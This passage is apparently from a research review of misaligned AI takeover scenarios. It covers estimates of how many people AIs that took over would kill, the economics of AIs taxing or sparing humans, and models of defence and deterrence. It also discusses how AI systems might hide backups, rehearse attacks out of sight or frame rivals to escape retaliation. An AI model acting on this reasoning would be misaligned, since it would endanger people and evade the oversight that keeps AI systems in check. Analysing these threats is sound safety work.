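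The most important case in a multipolar world is a race among AIs that cannot coordinate. If, for illustration, each AI's industry doubled every month, an AI that paused for a month to build shelters would end up half the size of a rival that did not. Even with a doubling time of a year, it would fall about 6 per cent behind. If all the AIs paused together, they would lose almost nothing. Christiano thinks that conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because going a few days faster can win one of them a much larger share. A cooperative arrangement would remove this danger only if it covered the pace of expansion as well as open attacks.

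An AI may also never get round to keeping humans alive. Human organisations are bad at tasks that take few resources but are unrelated to their main work, though Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to fail in this way.

He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because others, such as aliens they might meet later, would reward them for it. He puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20 per cent, so the chance that such a motive exists and is enough is roughly 70 per cent. After some adjustments, he gives a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large part of humanity, which he later raised to about 35 per cent in the comments. He describes the essay as low-effort notes, and the percentages are guesses, but the reasoning helps show where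 the danger lies.

A fight for power is more dangerous to people than industrial growth. An AI that valued people's survival at a billionth of everything it hopes to own would kill them all if doing so raised its chance of winning by more than about one in a billion. Greenblatt therefore thinks a slight wish to keep people alive would prevent few deaths during a takeover, and only a strong one, among the AI's main aims, could prevent many. He guesses that about a quarter of people would die in the takeover itself if industrial expansion did not cause extinction. Counting every cause, he expects a misaligned takeover to kill about half of all people and gives extinction a 25 per cent chance.

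One commenter thought this too optimistic, because starting a nuclear war might be the quickest route to power, and a system in a multipolar world risks another moving first. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity. Even if he is right, a system would still have reason to act before its rivals do.

### Whether a billionth is a small amount

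The most direct objection to Greenblatt's argument is that a billionth of the reachable universe is still at least a galaxy. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on what humanity could expect if AIs took charge, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, so a billionth would be four. A commenter compared the choice to buying fruit, where somebody who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches instead of spending 1 per cent of the budget on apples. An AI that slightly likes having people around might likewise always choose the galaxies.

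Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring. Write N for the number of galaxies the AI could have, c for the number it would lose by sparing people, and w for how much it cares. If it adds up value galaxy by galaxy, w is the number of galaxies it would trade for people's survival, and it spares them when

w > c

If it cares in proportion to its wealth, w is the share of its resources that it would give up, and it spares them when

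w > c / N

If the universe were ten times as large, with the same fraction at stake, the galaxy-by-galaxy AI would need to care ten times as much about humans to keep them alive, while the proportional AI's decision would stay the same. Greenblatt expects AIs to have at least some proportional concern, and he notes that even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

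His example shows that minds like this exist, but the only ones observed so far are human. Another commenter thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to share a human failure to take large numbers seriously. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* relies on the possibility that AIs that learn from human writing might pick up human attitudes. The essay compares people to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which humans would probably save from dying out if doing so were safe and took almost no resources.

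Even proportional caring might not be enough if the AI cares about a great many things. One participant in the discussion pointed out that people would compete with everything else to which the AI wanted to give a similar fraction of its resources, and that keeping them alive is unusual in requiring a delay at the very start. In later comments, Greenblatt gave only a 35 per cent chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He gave a higher chance, about 75 per cent, that payment from others would persuade them to do so, if the AIs were interested in such trades and nobody offered more for some other outcome. Such a buyer might be just as happy with stored copies of people.

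### Policing people with drones

Humans who are kept alive might also pose a threat. Soares argues that humans who had just built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them sounds much easier than watching them well enough to prevent it. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce its chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

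Another commenter on the essay estimated that several superintelligent AI police officers for every person would use little energy compared with what that person gets from food. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* explores what would happen if AI could do the work of top professionals on the same power. Five such AIs would use about 100 watts, roughly as much as a resting body. Five for each of 8.2 billion people would use about 820 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. That would be an enormous amount of power for an AI that had only today's power stations, but a negligible amount for one that had built its own in space.

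In another online exchange on the same question, one participant imagined small drones that follow every person and can block any physical action, along with controls built into every computer. An opponent doubted that this could work forever, because some genius might eventually work out in his head how to build an AI and find a hidden place to run it. The opponent also made a better point, that the resources needed for the drones should be compared with those needed to kill everyone, which might take less than a day. Both could be tiny fractions of the AI's resources, but the AI would have to care about people at least enough to spend the difference.

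The cost of policing humans is a poor guide to the cost of defending them, even though guards who can restrain people could also protect them. The police in this exchange only have to outwit humans, while a bodyguard in a multipolar world would have to stop the machines of another superintelligence.

### The cost of defending people

Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of what it would cost to defend the whole human population against a determined AI attacker. The prices of shelters, filters and interceptors vary too widely for any single figure to be right. As an invented example, suppose protection costs $1,000 per person per year, or $8.2 trillion for 8.2 billion people. That is about 8 per cent of world output if output is $100 trillion. In an economy 100 times larger, the same protection would take about 0.08 per cent.

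Several of the poorest countries produce less than $1,000 per person a year, so they could not pay for this protection even if they spent their entire output on it. Unless someone richer paid, their people would be the weak link an attacker could exploit.

The drop from 8 per cent to 0.08 per cent assumes that the threat stays the same while the economy grows a hundredfold, but attackers live in that economy too. If an attacker controls a share s of world output and spends all of it on the attack, and R is the offence-defence balance as Garfinkel and Dafoe define it, the defender has to spend

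D = R × s × (world output)

and the defence takes a share R × s of world output, however large that output is. With R at 5 and an attacker who holds a thousandth of the economy, defence takes half of 1 per cent. Today that means $500 billion against an attack of $100 billion. In the larger economy it means $50 trillion against $10 trillion, which is about $6,100 for every person instead of $61. Growth has not made the defence any easier to afford.

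The formula treats R as fixed, but R can change in either direction. The economy may grow while the population hardly does, and people will still have a limited number of rooms to filter. Once nearly every room has a filter, extra spending on attacks may do little more damage. Buterin similarly argues in *My response to AI 2027* that the attacker's rapid progress would also make germ defences easier to install everywhere.

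But growth also helps small attackers. If an attack always costs $10 million, someone with savings of $100,000 today could afford it once everyone was 100 times richer. A defence that was adequate when only governments could afford such an attack would then have to work against millions of individuals. Where growth comes from cheaper thinking, as in Shulman's world of 20-watt professionals, design work becomes cheaper for attackers as well as defenders.

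### An AI that profits from people

An AI might protect people out of self-interest. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies old economic arguments about bandits and kings to an AI that doesn't care about human welfare but wants something people produce. In his example, an AI needs zinc to make paperclips and can either buy it or steal it. Each of his cases removes a constraint the AI faced in the previous one.

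| Situation | What restrains the AI | When the restraint works | What people get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish theft | The punishment | Punishing costs people less than being robbed | The market price |
| The AI is too strong to punish, but people can move to a rival AI | The loss of its producers | The AI is patient enough | They lose only part of their output |
| One AI rules and nobody can leave | Ruined people produce less | The AI is patient enough | They pay a tax |
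| The AI has only one chance to take anything | People produce only what they need themselves | Waiting for goods beats ignoring people | Payment in advance |

The middle two cases share a formula. Let S be what the AI gains by taking everything in one year, T what it gains each year by taking a moderate share, and s what it gains each year after people have fled or lost the will to produce. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain now. Moderation pays for ever, so it is worth T / (1 − δ). Theft is worth S now and s in every later year. The AI holds back when

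T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Taking everything from a population might yield 100 at once and 10 a year afterwards, while taking a moderate share yields 40 a year. Moderation is then worthwhile only if δ, the value of next year's income relative to this year's, is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects an AI to meet such a threshold easily, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It may even commit to a fixed tax so that people produce more.

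The last case draws on a study of bandits and traders in precolonial west central Africa. Nobody can steal zinc that people have not mined yet. If people keep only enough zinc for themselves, the AI gains almost nothing by robbing them, so it may prefer to pay first and collect the zinc later. It will do so when the later delivery, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much to it as ignoring people.

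Thompson concludes that people face the worst outcome only if they cannot punish the AI, cannot leave, and are dealing with an AI that does not care about the future. In every other case he expects them to do better, though not necessarily well.

### When human work is worth little

The model depends on people producing something worth having. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that even a producer who is better at everything gains by leaving some jobs to others. A superintelligence that could mine zinc faster than people might still prefer to spend its time building spacecraft and leave the mining to them.

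Comparative advantage guarantees that humans and AI systems could both gain from trade at some price, but that price may be too low for humans to live on. Shulman describes a world in which a cent of electricity can do work that now costs hundreds of dollars. If a cent buys the equivalent of an hour of human labour, a person who works 2,000 hours a year produces $20 worth, and an AI that taxed half of it would collect $10.

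Thompson's formula assumes that the AI gains less each year from a ruined population than from a taxed one, so that s is smaller than T. If the AI can put its own machines on the land, s may be larger than T. If s rises from 10 to 50 in the example above, δ has to be at least 60/50, or 1.2, but even a perfectly patient AI has a δ of only 1. The patience that protected people in Thompson's cases now puts them at risk, because a patient AI gives more weight to the many years of better use it would get from the land. Advance payment also fails, since an AI that can make its own zinc does as well by ignoring people as by trading with them.

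Soares makes the same point with horses. Their numbers fell sharply after the car arrived, and the remaining horses are there because some people like them.

Thompson suggests that an AI that needs nothing from humans would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People could then pay it to be careful, and the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find the money. But it is not obvious what they would pay with, since such an AI does not want anything they own.

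Self-interest therefore protects people only while AI systems depend on them, as Mohseni's condition for trade also implies.

### When somebody else attacks

In Thompson's model, the AI that might rob people is also the only danger they face. Suppose instead that this AI has settled down to tax them and a rival wants to kill them. Each year the AI would spend, roughly, no more on defending them than the chance of losing them that year multiplied by what they are worth to it. With a tax of $2,000 per person, a δ of 0.95 and a 1 per cent yearly risk, the taxes are worth 2,000/0.05, or $40,000 per person, so the AI would pay up to $400 a year per person for protection that removed the risk completely. That is less than half of the $1,000 in the earlier illustration. With a δ of 0.99 it would pay up to $2,000, which is more than enough to keep people safe. If the tax were only $10, it would pay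 no more than $10 even with a δ of 0.99.

Moving to a rival AI is also a weaker remedy here, because a rival won't want more people if their work is worth little. The rivals Thompson describes compete only by offering better terms, but a real one might find it easier to kill the people another AI taxes than to attract them, and killing them would weaken its competitor. Payment in advance protects people from the AI that pays, but another AI can still take the zinc once it has been mined.

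People might pay for their own protection out of property instead of wages. If they owned 1 per cent of an economy 100 times the size of today's, their income would equal the whole of present world output, and the $1,000 a year would again take about 8 per cent of it. They would have good reason to pay. Thompson cites an estimate by the economist Charles Jones that it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of output every year to avert catastrophic risk from AI, which is about $120 per person today. But the income depends on someone enforcing people's claim to it against AIs that could ignore it, so it is only as secure as the cooperative arrangement.

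### What a stronger AI would offer

Even an AI able to kill everyone might prefer a settlement, because war costs the winner something too. The size of that cost limits what people could get. Count everything the two sides might divide as 1. Let p be the AI's chance of winning a war and c the share of the total that winning would cost it. Fighting is worth p − c to the AI, so it will accept only a deal that leaves it at least that much. The share x that goes to people therefore cannot exceed

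x = 1 − p + c

If the AI is 99.9 per cent sure of winning and the war would use up a thousandth of the total, people can get at most 0.2 per cent of it. That share of today's output is $24 per person per year. The same share of the world's land is an area about the size of Italy, which would have to hold 8.2 billion people and their farms at more than twenty times the population density of Bangladesh. In an economy 100 times larger, people would get $2,400 each per year, enough for a modest life, though protection at $1,000 a year would take a large part of that.

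These figures are the most that people could get, and the AI might offer less. People could ask for more if they could destroy something the AI needed, but an AI spread over many sites would give them few targets. Their position also weakens over time, because p rises and c falls as the AI grows. Mohseni's point about promises from a party that is growing stronger applies to any settlement.

A settlement may not cover everybody either. Thompson argues that even an AI that enslaved people would give them food, medical care and education, because torture and neglect reduce output. That reasoning protects children, who will work one day, but not people too old or ill to produce anything. Even the people a settlement covers might get poor terms. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that people could live well on a tiny share of the universe's resources but could never grow to match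 the AIs in charge. In the comments, its author accepted that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let the present population die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

The essay argues that the danger of catastrophe or extinction comes mainly before AIs have an overwhelming advantage, because afterwards people pose no threat and keeping them alive takes few resources. But the incentives to protect people that Thompson describes are strongest early on, while AIs still need human workers. The worst time for people could therefore fall in between, when machines can do the mining and repairs themselves but AIs still need every power station to compete with each other. A ruler would then collect too little from people to pay for their defence, and might not yet be rich enough to defend them out of slight goodwill.

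## Mathematical models of defence against many attackers

Suppose each attack has the same probability p of getting through, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. A defence then stops all of n attempts with probability

(1 − p)^n

A defence that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of stopping 100 attacks in a row. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping 1,000, it can fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. When the total risk is small, it is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds, so if an attacker can make ten times as many attempts, the defence must fail one-tenth as often to keep the risk the same. The Irish Republican Army made a similar point when it told Margaret Thatcher's government "we have only to be lucky once", after nearly killing her with a bomb in 1984.

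A defence that has to last for ever will eventually fail if p stays constant, but it can survive if p keeps falling. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, use the result that an event is certain to happen eventually if its chances in successive rounds add up to infinity. They apply this to finding and fixing flaws, but it also applies to breaches, so a lasting defence needs yearly risks with a finite total. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and shrinks by a tenth every year, the total is 10 per cent, and the chance of never suffering a breach is about 90 per cent.

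The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success, p. A superintelligent attacker would study its failures, and it might practise mostly in simulation, where the defenders would learn nothing from its attempts. Its first real attempt could then have a much higher p than defenders would expect from earlier attacks.

### Layers that fail together

Adding layers of defence lowers p, the chance that a single attack succeeds. Three independent layers that each fail 5 per cent of the time will all fail together about once in 8,000 attempts, which gives a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100 attacks. If each attack also carries a 1 per cent chance of a common-cause failure, such as a power cut that stops all three layers, the total chance of failure rises to about 1 per cent and the chance of surviving 100 attacks drops to 36 per cent. A fourth layer that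 needed the same power supply would hardly change either figure.

The figure of 1 in 8,000 is also too optimistic if layers merely tend to fail together. The correct calculation multiplies the chance that the first layer fails by the chance that the second fails once the first has, and so on. Majumdar and Chavan give the same warning about multiplying a rate of finding flaws by a rate of fixing them. An attacker that has beaten one layer is probably skilled, so its chance against each of the others may be 50 per cent rather than 5. The attack then succeeds once in 80 attempts. This is the more likely case with a superintelligence, because the skill that got it past one layer should also help with the others.

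The layers can also fail together because of their design. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that all three share a hidden flaw that lets an informed attacker through every time, perhaps because one AI system designed them all. The chance of surviving 100 attacks is then about 98 per cent, far better than with the power cuts. But every city that bought the equipment would have the same flaw. Local power cuts would disable cities' defences one at a time, and it is practically impossible for all of them to fail on the same day. With the shared flaw, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all do. The shared flaw is therefore the greater concern for preventing extinction, although the power cuts are the greater concern for preventing every death.

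### Weakest-link and best-shot goods

Attackers can also choose where to strike. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a defender who has to hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. With many fronts, defending is worth no more to the defender than giving up, even if the defence has an advantage on each front, and sometimes the defender gives up without any effort. The result assumes that losing one front means losing everything, which is closer to the truth for attacks with germs than for attacks with drones.

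When many people share a defence, its strength depends on how their efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a shared benefit add up, but *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other cases. Everyone receives the smallest amount that anybody contributes to a weakest-link good, and the largest amount that anybody contributes to a best-shot good. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) illustrates all three cases with city walls. Efforts add up if a wall's strength depends on everyone's combined work. Only the lowest stretch matters if attackers climb over at the lowest point, and only the highest wall matters if the city has several, one inside another.

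Protective measures for people fall on both sides of the line, with some in between.

| Measure | Whose effort counts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Checking travellers for a germ at borders | Mostly the laxest country's | An infected person who gets in there can travel on |
| Checking orders for made-to-order DNA | The laxest firm's | An attacker can order from the firm that does not check |
| Inventing a vaccine | The most successful laboratory's | One working recipe can serve everyone |
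| Noticing a new germ | The first to notice | One early alarm is enough if the finder shares it |
| Vaccinating people and filtering air | Everyone's, the least protected places most of all | Each dose or filter prevents some infections, but an outbreak can persist where there are few |

*Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) uses the term "weaker-link" for goods that fall between the plain sum and the extreme case. Low contributions to these goods count for more than high ones but don't decide the outcome alone. In practice, border checks are probably weaker-link goods too, since a strict country still delays a germ that its neighbours have let in.

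Hirshleifer's main result sounds encouraging. People tend to contribute too little to shared goods because they can rely on others, but this problem is milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. With a weakest-link good, others can't make up for a member who does less, so the whole group is worse off, including that member. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed the prediction in experiments where players contributed one after another.

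It is less encouraging when the members differ. Let P(x) be the chance that the defence holds if every member makes an effort of x, and suppose that each member values success at 1 and pays c for a unit of effort. No member gains by doing more than whichever of them stops first. As Varian shows, the group therefore stops at the point where one more unit of effort would raise P by

the highest c among the members

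although together they would do best to go on until it raised P by only

the average c

Suppose that the chance of failure is e^(−x), where x is the lowest effort any member makes, so that each extra unit of effort reduces it by the same proportion. If each member looks after only its own interests, the chance of failure equals the highest cost any member faces per unit of effort, measured as a fraction of its loss from failure. If the members minimise their combined costs, including losses from failure, it equals the average of those costs. With nine members whose cost is 0.01 and one whose cost is 0.2, the chance of failure is 20 per cent in the first case and 2.9 per cent in the second. The nine could pay the tenth to make the extra effort with about a sixth of what they would gain.

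In a cooperative arrangement, the tenth member might be a poor country, and the other nine would have good reason to pay for its filters and border posts. It might also be an AI system that gains nothing from human safety and so would contribute nothing. Varian finds that making members of a weakest-link group pay damages whenever the system fails is generally not enough to get the right effort from them. The rule that works sets a standard of care and penalises only those who fall below it. Applying it to AI systems would require inspecting each member's laboratories and factories, with inspectors who can recognise what a superintelligence is doing there.

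Best-shot goods have the opposite problem. One AI system that cares about people can pay for a vaccine without anyone's agreement, and the others will probably let it. But it will weigh the cost against its own benefit rather than the whole group's, so it may start too late or spend too little.

### When both sides spend more

How hard it is to cover every weak point also depends on the size of the budgets. Garfinkel and Dafoe, whose formula lets the offence-defence balance change with spending, found the same pattern in simple models of two very different kinds of attack.

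One of them is a search for software flaws. A system has N flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find some at random. The defender fixes what it finds, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to be left with

A × (N − D) / N

The other is an invasion. The attacker can strike at any of N points on a border and the defender cannot guess which, so it spreads its force evenly. The attacker needs a certain local advantage to break through, but no side can usefully pack more than a certain force into one point. With ten flaws or ten points, a required advantage of two to one, and equal effort on both sides, the models give these results:

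| Effort on each side | Usable flaws left to the attacker | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the software column, effort is the number of flaws each side finds. In the invasion column, one unit of effort is the largest force that fits at one point. As both sides increase their effort from a low level, the attacker gains at first, because there are plenty of gaps and it needs only a few. Eventually the defender covers every point so well that the attacker has nowhere left to concentrate an attack, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call saturation. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies gave out false information about where they would land, which forced Germany to spread its troops along the coast. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that much larger armies on both sides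 would have helped Germany, because it could then have defended every plausible beach.

They list four conditions that are together enough to produce the reversal. The defender must be able to make any single point safe. With enough money, it must be able to make every point safe at once. With less money, it must be forced to leave gaps the attacker can exploit. The attack must do real damage if it succeeds at any point, and fail only if it fails at every point.

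Missile defence seems to break the condition about covering every point. If an attacker fires A missiles at a ship, the ship fires D interceptors spread evenly among them, each interceptor hits with probability P, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability Q, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If P is 0.8 and Q is 0.5, ten missiles hit when 100 missiles face 100 interceptors. With 1,000 of each, 100 hit, and hits keep rising in proportion to spending. To keep the expected number of hits at one, the defender needs about 2.4 interceptors per missile against 100 missiles and about 5.3 against 10,000. A solid wall of interceptors would produce the reversal, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that anyone could build one, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

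Both models in the table assume that the defender actually spends more. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that many companies don't, because they have always been too unimportant to attack, and that this reasoning no longer holds once AI makes attacks cheap. A small country might make the same mistake by assuming it is too unimportant to be a target of biological attack.

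The models also assume a fixed number of points, which is probably the easiest assumption for a superintelligence to break. Suppose a defender has found all ten flaws in its system and the attacker, with equal effort, then discovers a new kind of weakness that adds ten more. Each side has found ten flaws out of twenty, and the attacker can expect to hold five usable ones, twice as many as at the worst moment in the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe also model only one round of fighting. They expect further rounds to leave the pattern much the same but have not examined this in depth.

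### Whether germs and small drones fit

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with germs to future work. Whether a defender can cover every point of attack depends on what counts as a point. If each possible germ is a point and a vaccine covers one, the defender can never cover them all. If the points are the places where people breathe shared air, their number is finite, and a rich enough society could put a filter or a germ-killing lamp in every one.

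Even so, no room would be perfectly safe, so the outcome depends on whether the leaks keep the reproduction number above 1. Let R₀ be that number without protection. If a share f of infections happens in protected places, and the protection there stops a share e of them, the outbreak shrinks when

R₀ × (1 − f × e) < 1

To contain a germ with an R₀ of 3, protection has to stop two thirds of all infections. For Buterin's imagined plague, with an R₀ of 18, it has to stop more than 94 per cent. Filters that stopped 90 per cent would leave the reproduction number at 1.8 even if they were in every room on Earth, and a vaccine that also halved transmission would bring it down to 0.9. Defence against a germ attack can therefore probably succeed, but only once the reproduction number falls below 1. Spending that lowers it from 18 to 2 delays the disaster but does not prevent it without further measures.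 An attacker able to design germs could aim for a higher R₀, or for a route that air filters do not cover, such as food or insects.

Small drones fit the conditions better than missiles do because they can hover, coordinate their movements and fight several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think it "plausible but far from certain" that large swarms on both sides would eventually favour the defence.

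These models describe attacks on a single target, such as a group of warships, but people are spread out. As an invented example, suppose the world's population lives in a million neighbourhoods of about 8,000 people each. Suppose also that an attacker can use up to 10,000 drones effectively in one neighbourhood and needs two for every defending drone. If defending drones cannot reach the next neighbourhood in time, each neighbourhood needs 5,000 of its own. The world would then need five billion defending drones, costing $2.5 trillion at $500 each, to be safe from an attacker who owns only 10,000.

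That is a terrible ratio against a small attacker, but it doesn't get worse as the attacker grows. In the model, once the five billion drones are in place, an attacker with ten thousand or ten billion breaks through nowhere, because it cannot fit more than 10,000 into any one place at a time. The cost of saturation depends on how many places there are to defend and how densely attackers can crowd into them, not on the attacker's budget. This is the best mathematical reason to think that growth could make people safer. Its weakness is that the model assumes a single round of fighting. An attacker could send a second wave of 10,000 before the defenders had replaced their losses. It could also build drones so small that many more would fit.

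### Defences that learn

Defenders can also look for weaknesses and repair them before anyone attacks. Majumdar and Chavan ask when this eventually leads to complete protection. They have AI systems in mind, which attackers can trick with cleverly worded instructions, but the mathematics is general. Suppose there are N possible attacks, each unrepaired one has at least a probability ε of coming to light in every round of testing, repairs work, and later changes never undo them. The chance that any attack remains possible after t rounds is then at most

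N × (1 − ε)^t

which shrinks towards zero. With 1,000 possible attacks and an ε of 1 per cent, about 1,150 rounds are enough to be 99 per cent sure that none remains. A million possible attacks would take only about 1,840 rounds, so the sheer number matters less than one might expect.

Repairs that stop a whole family of attacks help far more than repairs that stop only one. In a simple model, 1,000 possible attacks fall into ten families of 100, and testers find one attack at random in each round, possibly one already fixed. If each repair stops only the attack they found, fixing everything takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If each repair stops the whole family, it takes about 29. An air filter is a family-wide repair because it works against all airborne germs, including those nobody has invented yet, whereas most vaccines work against only one.

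The result is weaker if the list of possible attacks keeps growing. When a defence covers one more attack each day from an endless list, every attack eventually becomes harmless, but on any given day some attacks still work. Majumdar and Chavan conclude that eventual protection against each attack does not mean that the present risk is small, and a persistent attacker needs only one attack that works now.

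They also note that some flaws are discovered only when someone exploits them. Repairing the flaw can prevent a repeat, but the mathematical guarantee does not cover the original harm. This gap is acceptable for a chatbot, but it makes the guarantee useless against an attack that kills everyone. A superintelligence could also undermine the assumption about ε by finding attacks that human testers have no chance of discovering, however many rounds there are.

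### Deterrence and the attacker's dilemma

A defence does not have to be perfect if it makes attacking not worthwhile. In Varian's simplest contest, the outcome depends on how much harder the defender tries than the attacker. If the defender has the lower ratio of the cost of a unit of effort to the value of winning, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to discourage it. If the attacker has the lower ratio, it forces the defender to do everything it can. A defender who values a city enormously should usually win this contest, unless the attacker is trying to gain control of the world.

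Punishment is another way to spoil the bargain. Let d be the chance that defenders detect the attack in time, G the attacker's gain if they don't, and L its loss from punishment if they do. The attack is worthwhile when

(1 − d) × G > d × L

so deterrence works when

d > G / (G + L)

If an attacker loses its gain when caught, and the punishment is ten times as bad as the gain is good, a detection chance of about 9 per cent is enough to deter it. If the punishment and the gain are equal in size, the chance has to be more than half. But an attacker might keep its gain even when caught, for example if it wanted people dead and killed them before anyone traced the germ. The attack is then worthwhile when G > d × L, where G is the gain, d is the chance of detection and L is the loss from punishment. If G is larger than L, no chance of detection will deter the attacker.

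Cryptographers have worked out how little extra computation this kind of partial protection can require. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* considers parties who want to compute something together without showing one another their data. Earlier work mostly assumed either that everyone follows the rules, which is often unrealistic, or that some will do anything to cheat, which takes a lot of computation to guard against. The paper introduces the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. Its method guarantees that the honest parties detect any cheating with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor. One party prepares two scrambled copies of the calculation, and the other picks one at random to open and inspect. A party that tampers with one copy has an even chance of being caught. With ten copies, all but one of them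 opened, the chance is 90 per cent. The simplest version takes about twice the work of a protocol that assumes everyone is honest.

Inspectors in a cooperative arrangement could do something similar by asking to see a few of a member's laboratories, chosen at random at the last moment. A member might still cheat undetected, because the method only makes cheating risky. Aumann and Lindell also warn that the guarantee has to be tied to how often a party cheats, because one that cheats one time in a hundred cannot have more than a 1 per cent chance of exposure overall.

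Long attacks give defenders more chances to notice them. If an attack takes ten steps and defenders have a 20 per cent chance of noticing each one, they have an 89 per cent chance of noticing at least one. This is the formula for repeated attacks with the roles reversed, because the attacker must now go unnoticed at every step. Security specialists call this the attacker's dilemma. One of them, Richard Bejtlich, added in 2009 that bigger incidents are more likely to be noticed.

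The attacker's dilemma depends on conditions that a superintelligence could change. Plots by large groups often fail because somebody talks, but a single AI system running many copies of itself may have no member who would. It could also rehearse most of the steps out of sight. The dilemma also depends on defenders noticing the plot in time. Watching for suspicious purchases and laboratories gives them several chances to stop a germ before its release, but afterwards they can only race to contain it.

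Majumdar and Chavan combine prevention and repair in one condition. Let m be the rate at which defenders find and close an opening before anyone uses it, and μ the rate at which they repair the damage once someone has. Let v be what the attacker gains for each unit of time that its success lasts, r how quickly a unit of its effort finds openings, and c the cost of that effort. The attacker does best to make no effort at all when

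m × μ ≥ v × r / c

Suppose the right-hand side is 6, with rates measured per month. If defenders close two openings a month, they must complete three repairs a month, or one every ten days on average. Faster repair can make up for slower discovery, so under this rule quick vaccines matter as much as early warning in an epidemic. But the rule assumes that damage ends when the repair is complete. Death cannot be repaired, so μ is zero for people who die, and no rate of discovery is high enough.

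In the same model, the defender buys full deterrence only if its own loss from an attack is large enough compared with the cost. An AI system that values people only for the taxes they pay, like the ruler in Thompson's model, could therefore rationally accept some attacks. Spending on defence can also make attackers try harder. Majumdar and Chavan find that an attacker facing better discovery may initially work harder to keep up, although its chance of success does not rise. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes a related effect in computer security, where a defender's investment in AI increases what the attacker can gain by using AI to erode those defences.

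### Attackers that deterrence does not stop

A defender can punish an attacker only if it knows who attacked. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) distinguishes three mistakes a defender can make: missing an attack, blaming the wrong party and seeing an attack that never happened. In the paper's model, an attacker strikes when its gain, as a fraction of its loss from retaliation, is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. Suppose the gain is a fifth of that loss. The attacker is deterred if it would face retaliation 25 per cent of the time when it attacks and never otherwise. But if false alarms mean that it would face retaliation 10 per cent of the time even without attacking, attacking adds only 15 percentage points to the risk, and it attacks.

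Attackers can also hide behind one another. Suppose an attack has two suspects and there are no useful clues. If both were equally likely to attack, each is the culprit with probability one half. If one becomes nine times as likely to attack as the other, the probability that the other is the culprit drops to 10 per cent, so the other can attack more safely. According to American officials, Russian military hackers exploited this at the 2018 Winter Olympics by routing an attack through North Korean internet addresses. In 1998 American investigators at first blamed Iraq for break-ins at military computers that three teenagers had carried out.

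Baliga and colleagues show that better detection can weaken deterrence if it mostly turns up attacks that are hard to attribute. It may be best to retaliate less after the most ambiguous attacks. Uncertain attribution is a serious problem for an arrangement among several AI systems, because the others could attack and let a misaligned member with a bad reputation take the blame. A germ also carries no mark of who released it, and a superintelligence could design one to look like a rival's work.

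L is close to zero for attackers with nothing to lose, such as a system facing deletion or a person who expects to die in the attack, so d would have to be close to 1 to deter them.

Other attackers have plenty to lose but keep most of it out of reach. If the punishment is ten times as bad as the gain is good, a 9 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter an attack. But if the attacker has copies of itself and spare factories elsewhere, so that retaliation can reach only a twentieth of what it has, the loss falls to half the gain and the chance of detection has to be above 67 per cent. Any member of the arrangement could reduce what it would lose to retaliation in this way by hiding a few backups, long before it had decided to attack. People can hide very little of what they value, so the threat of retaliation still deters the humans in the arrangement when it no longer deters the machines.

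## Experiments on how far AI helps biological attackers

Not knowing how to make a weapon stops many of the attackers whom punishment would not deter. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year. Yet the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. People with the skill rarely want to kill, but AI might give the skill to people who do. Several groups have tried to measure how much AI helps in this way.

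### A laboratory trial with novices

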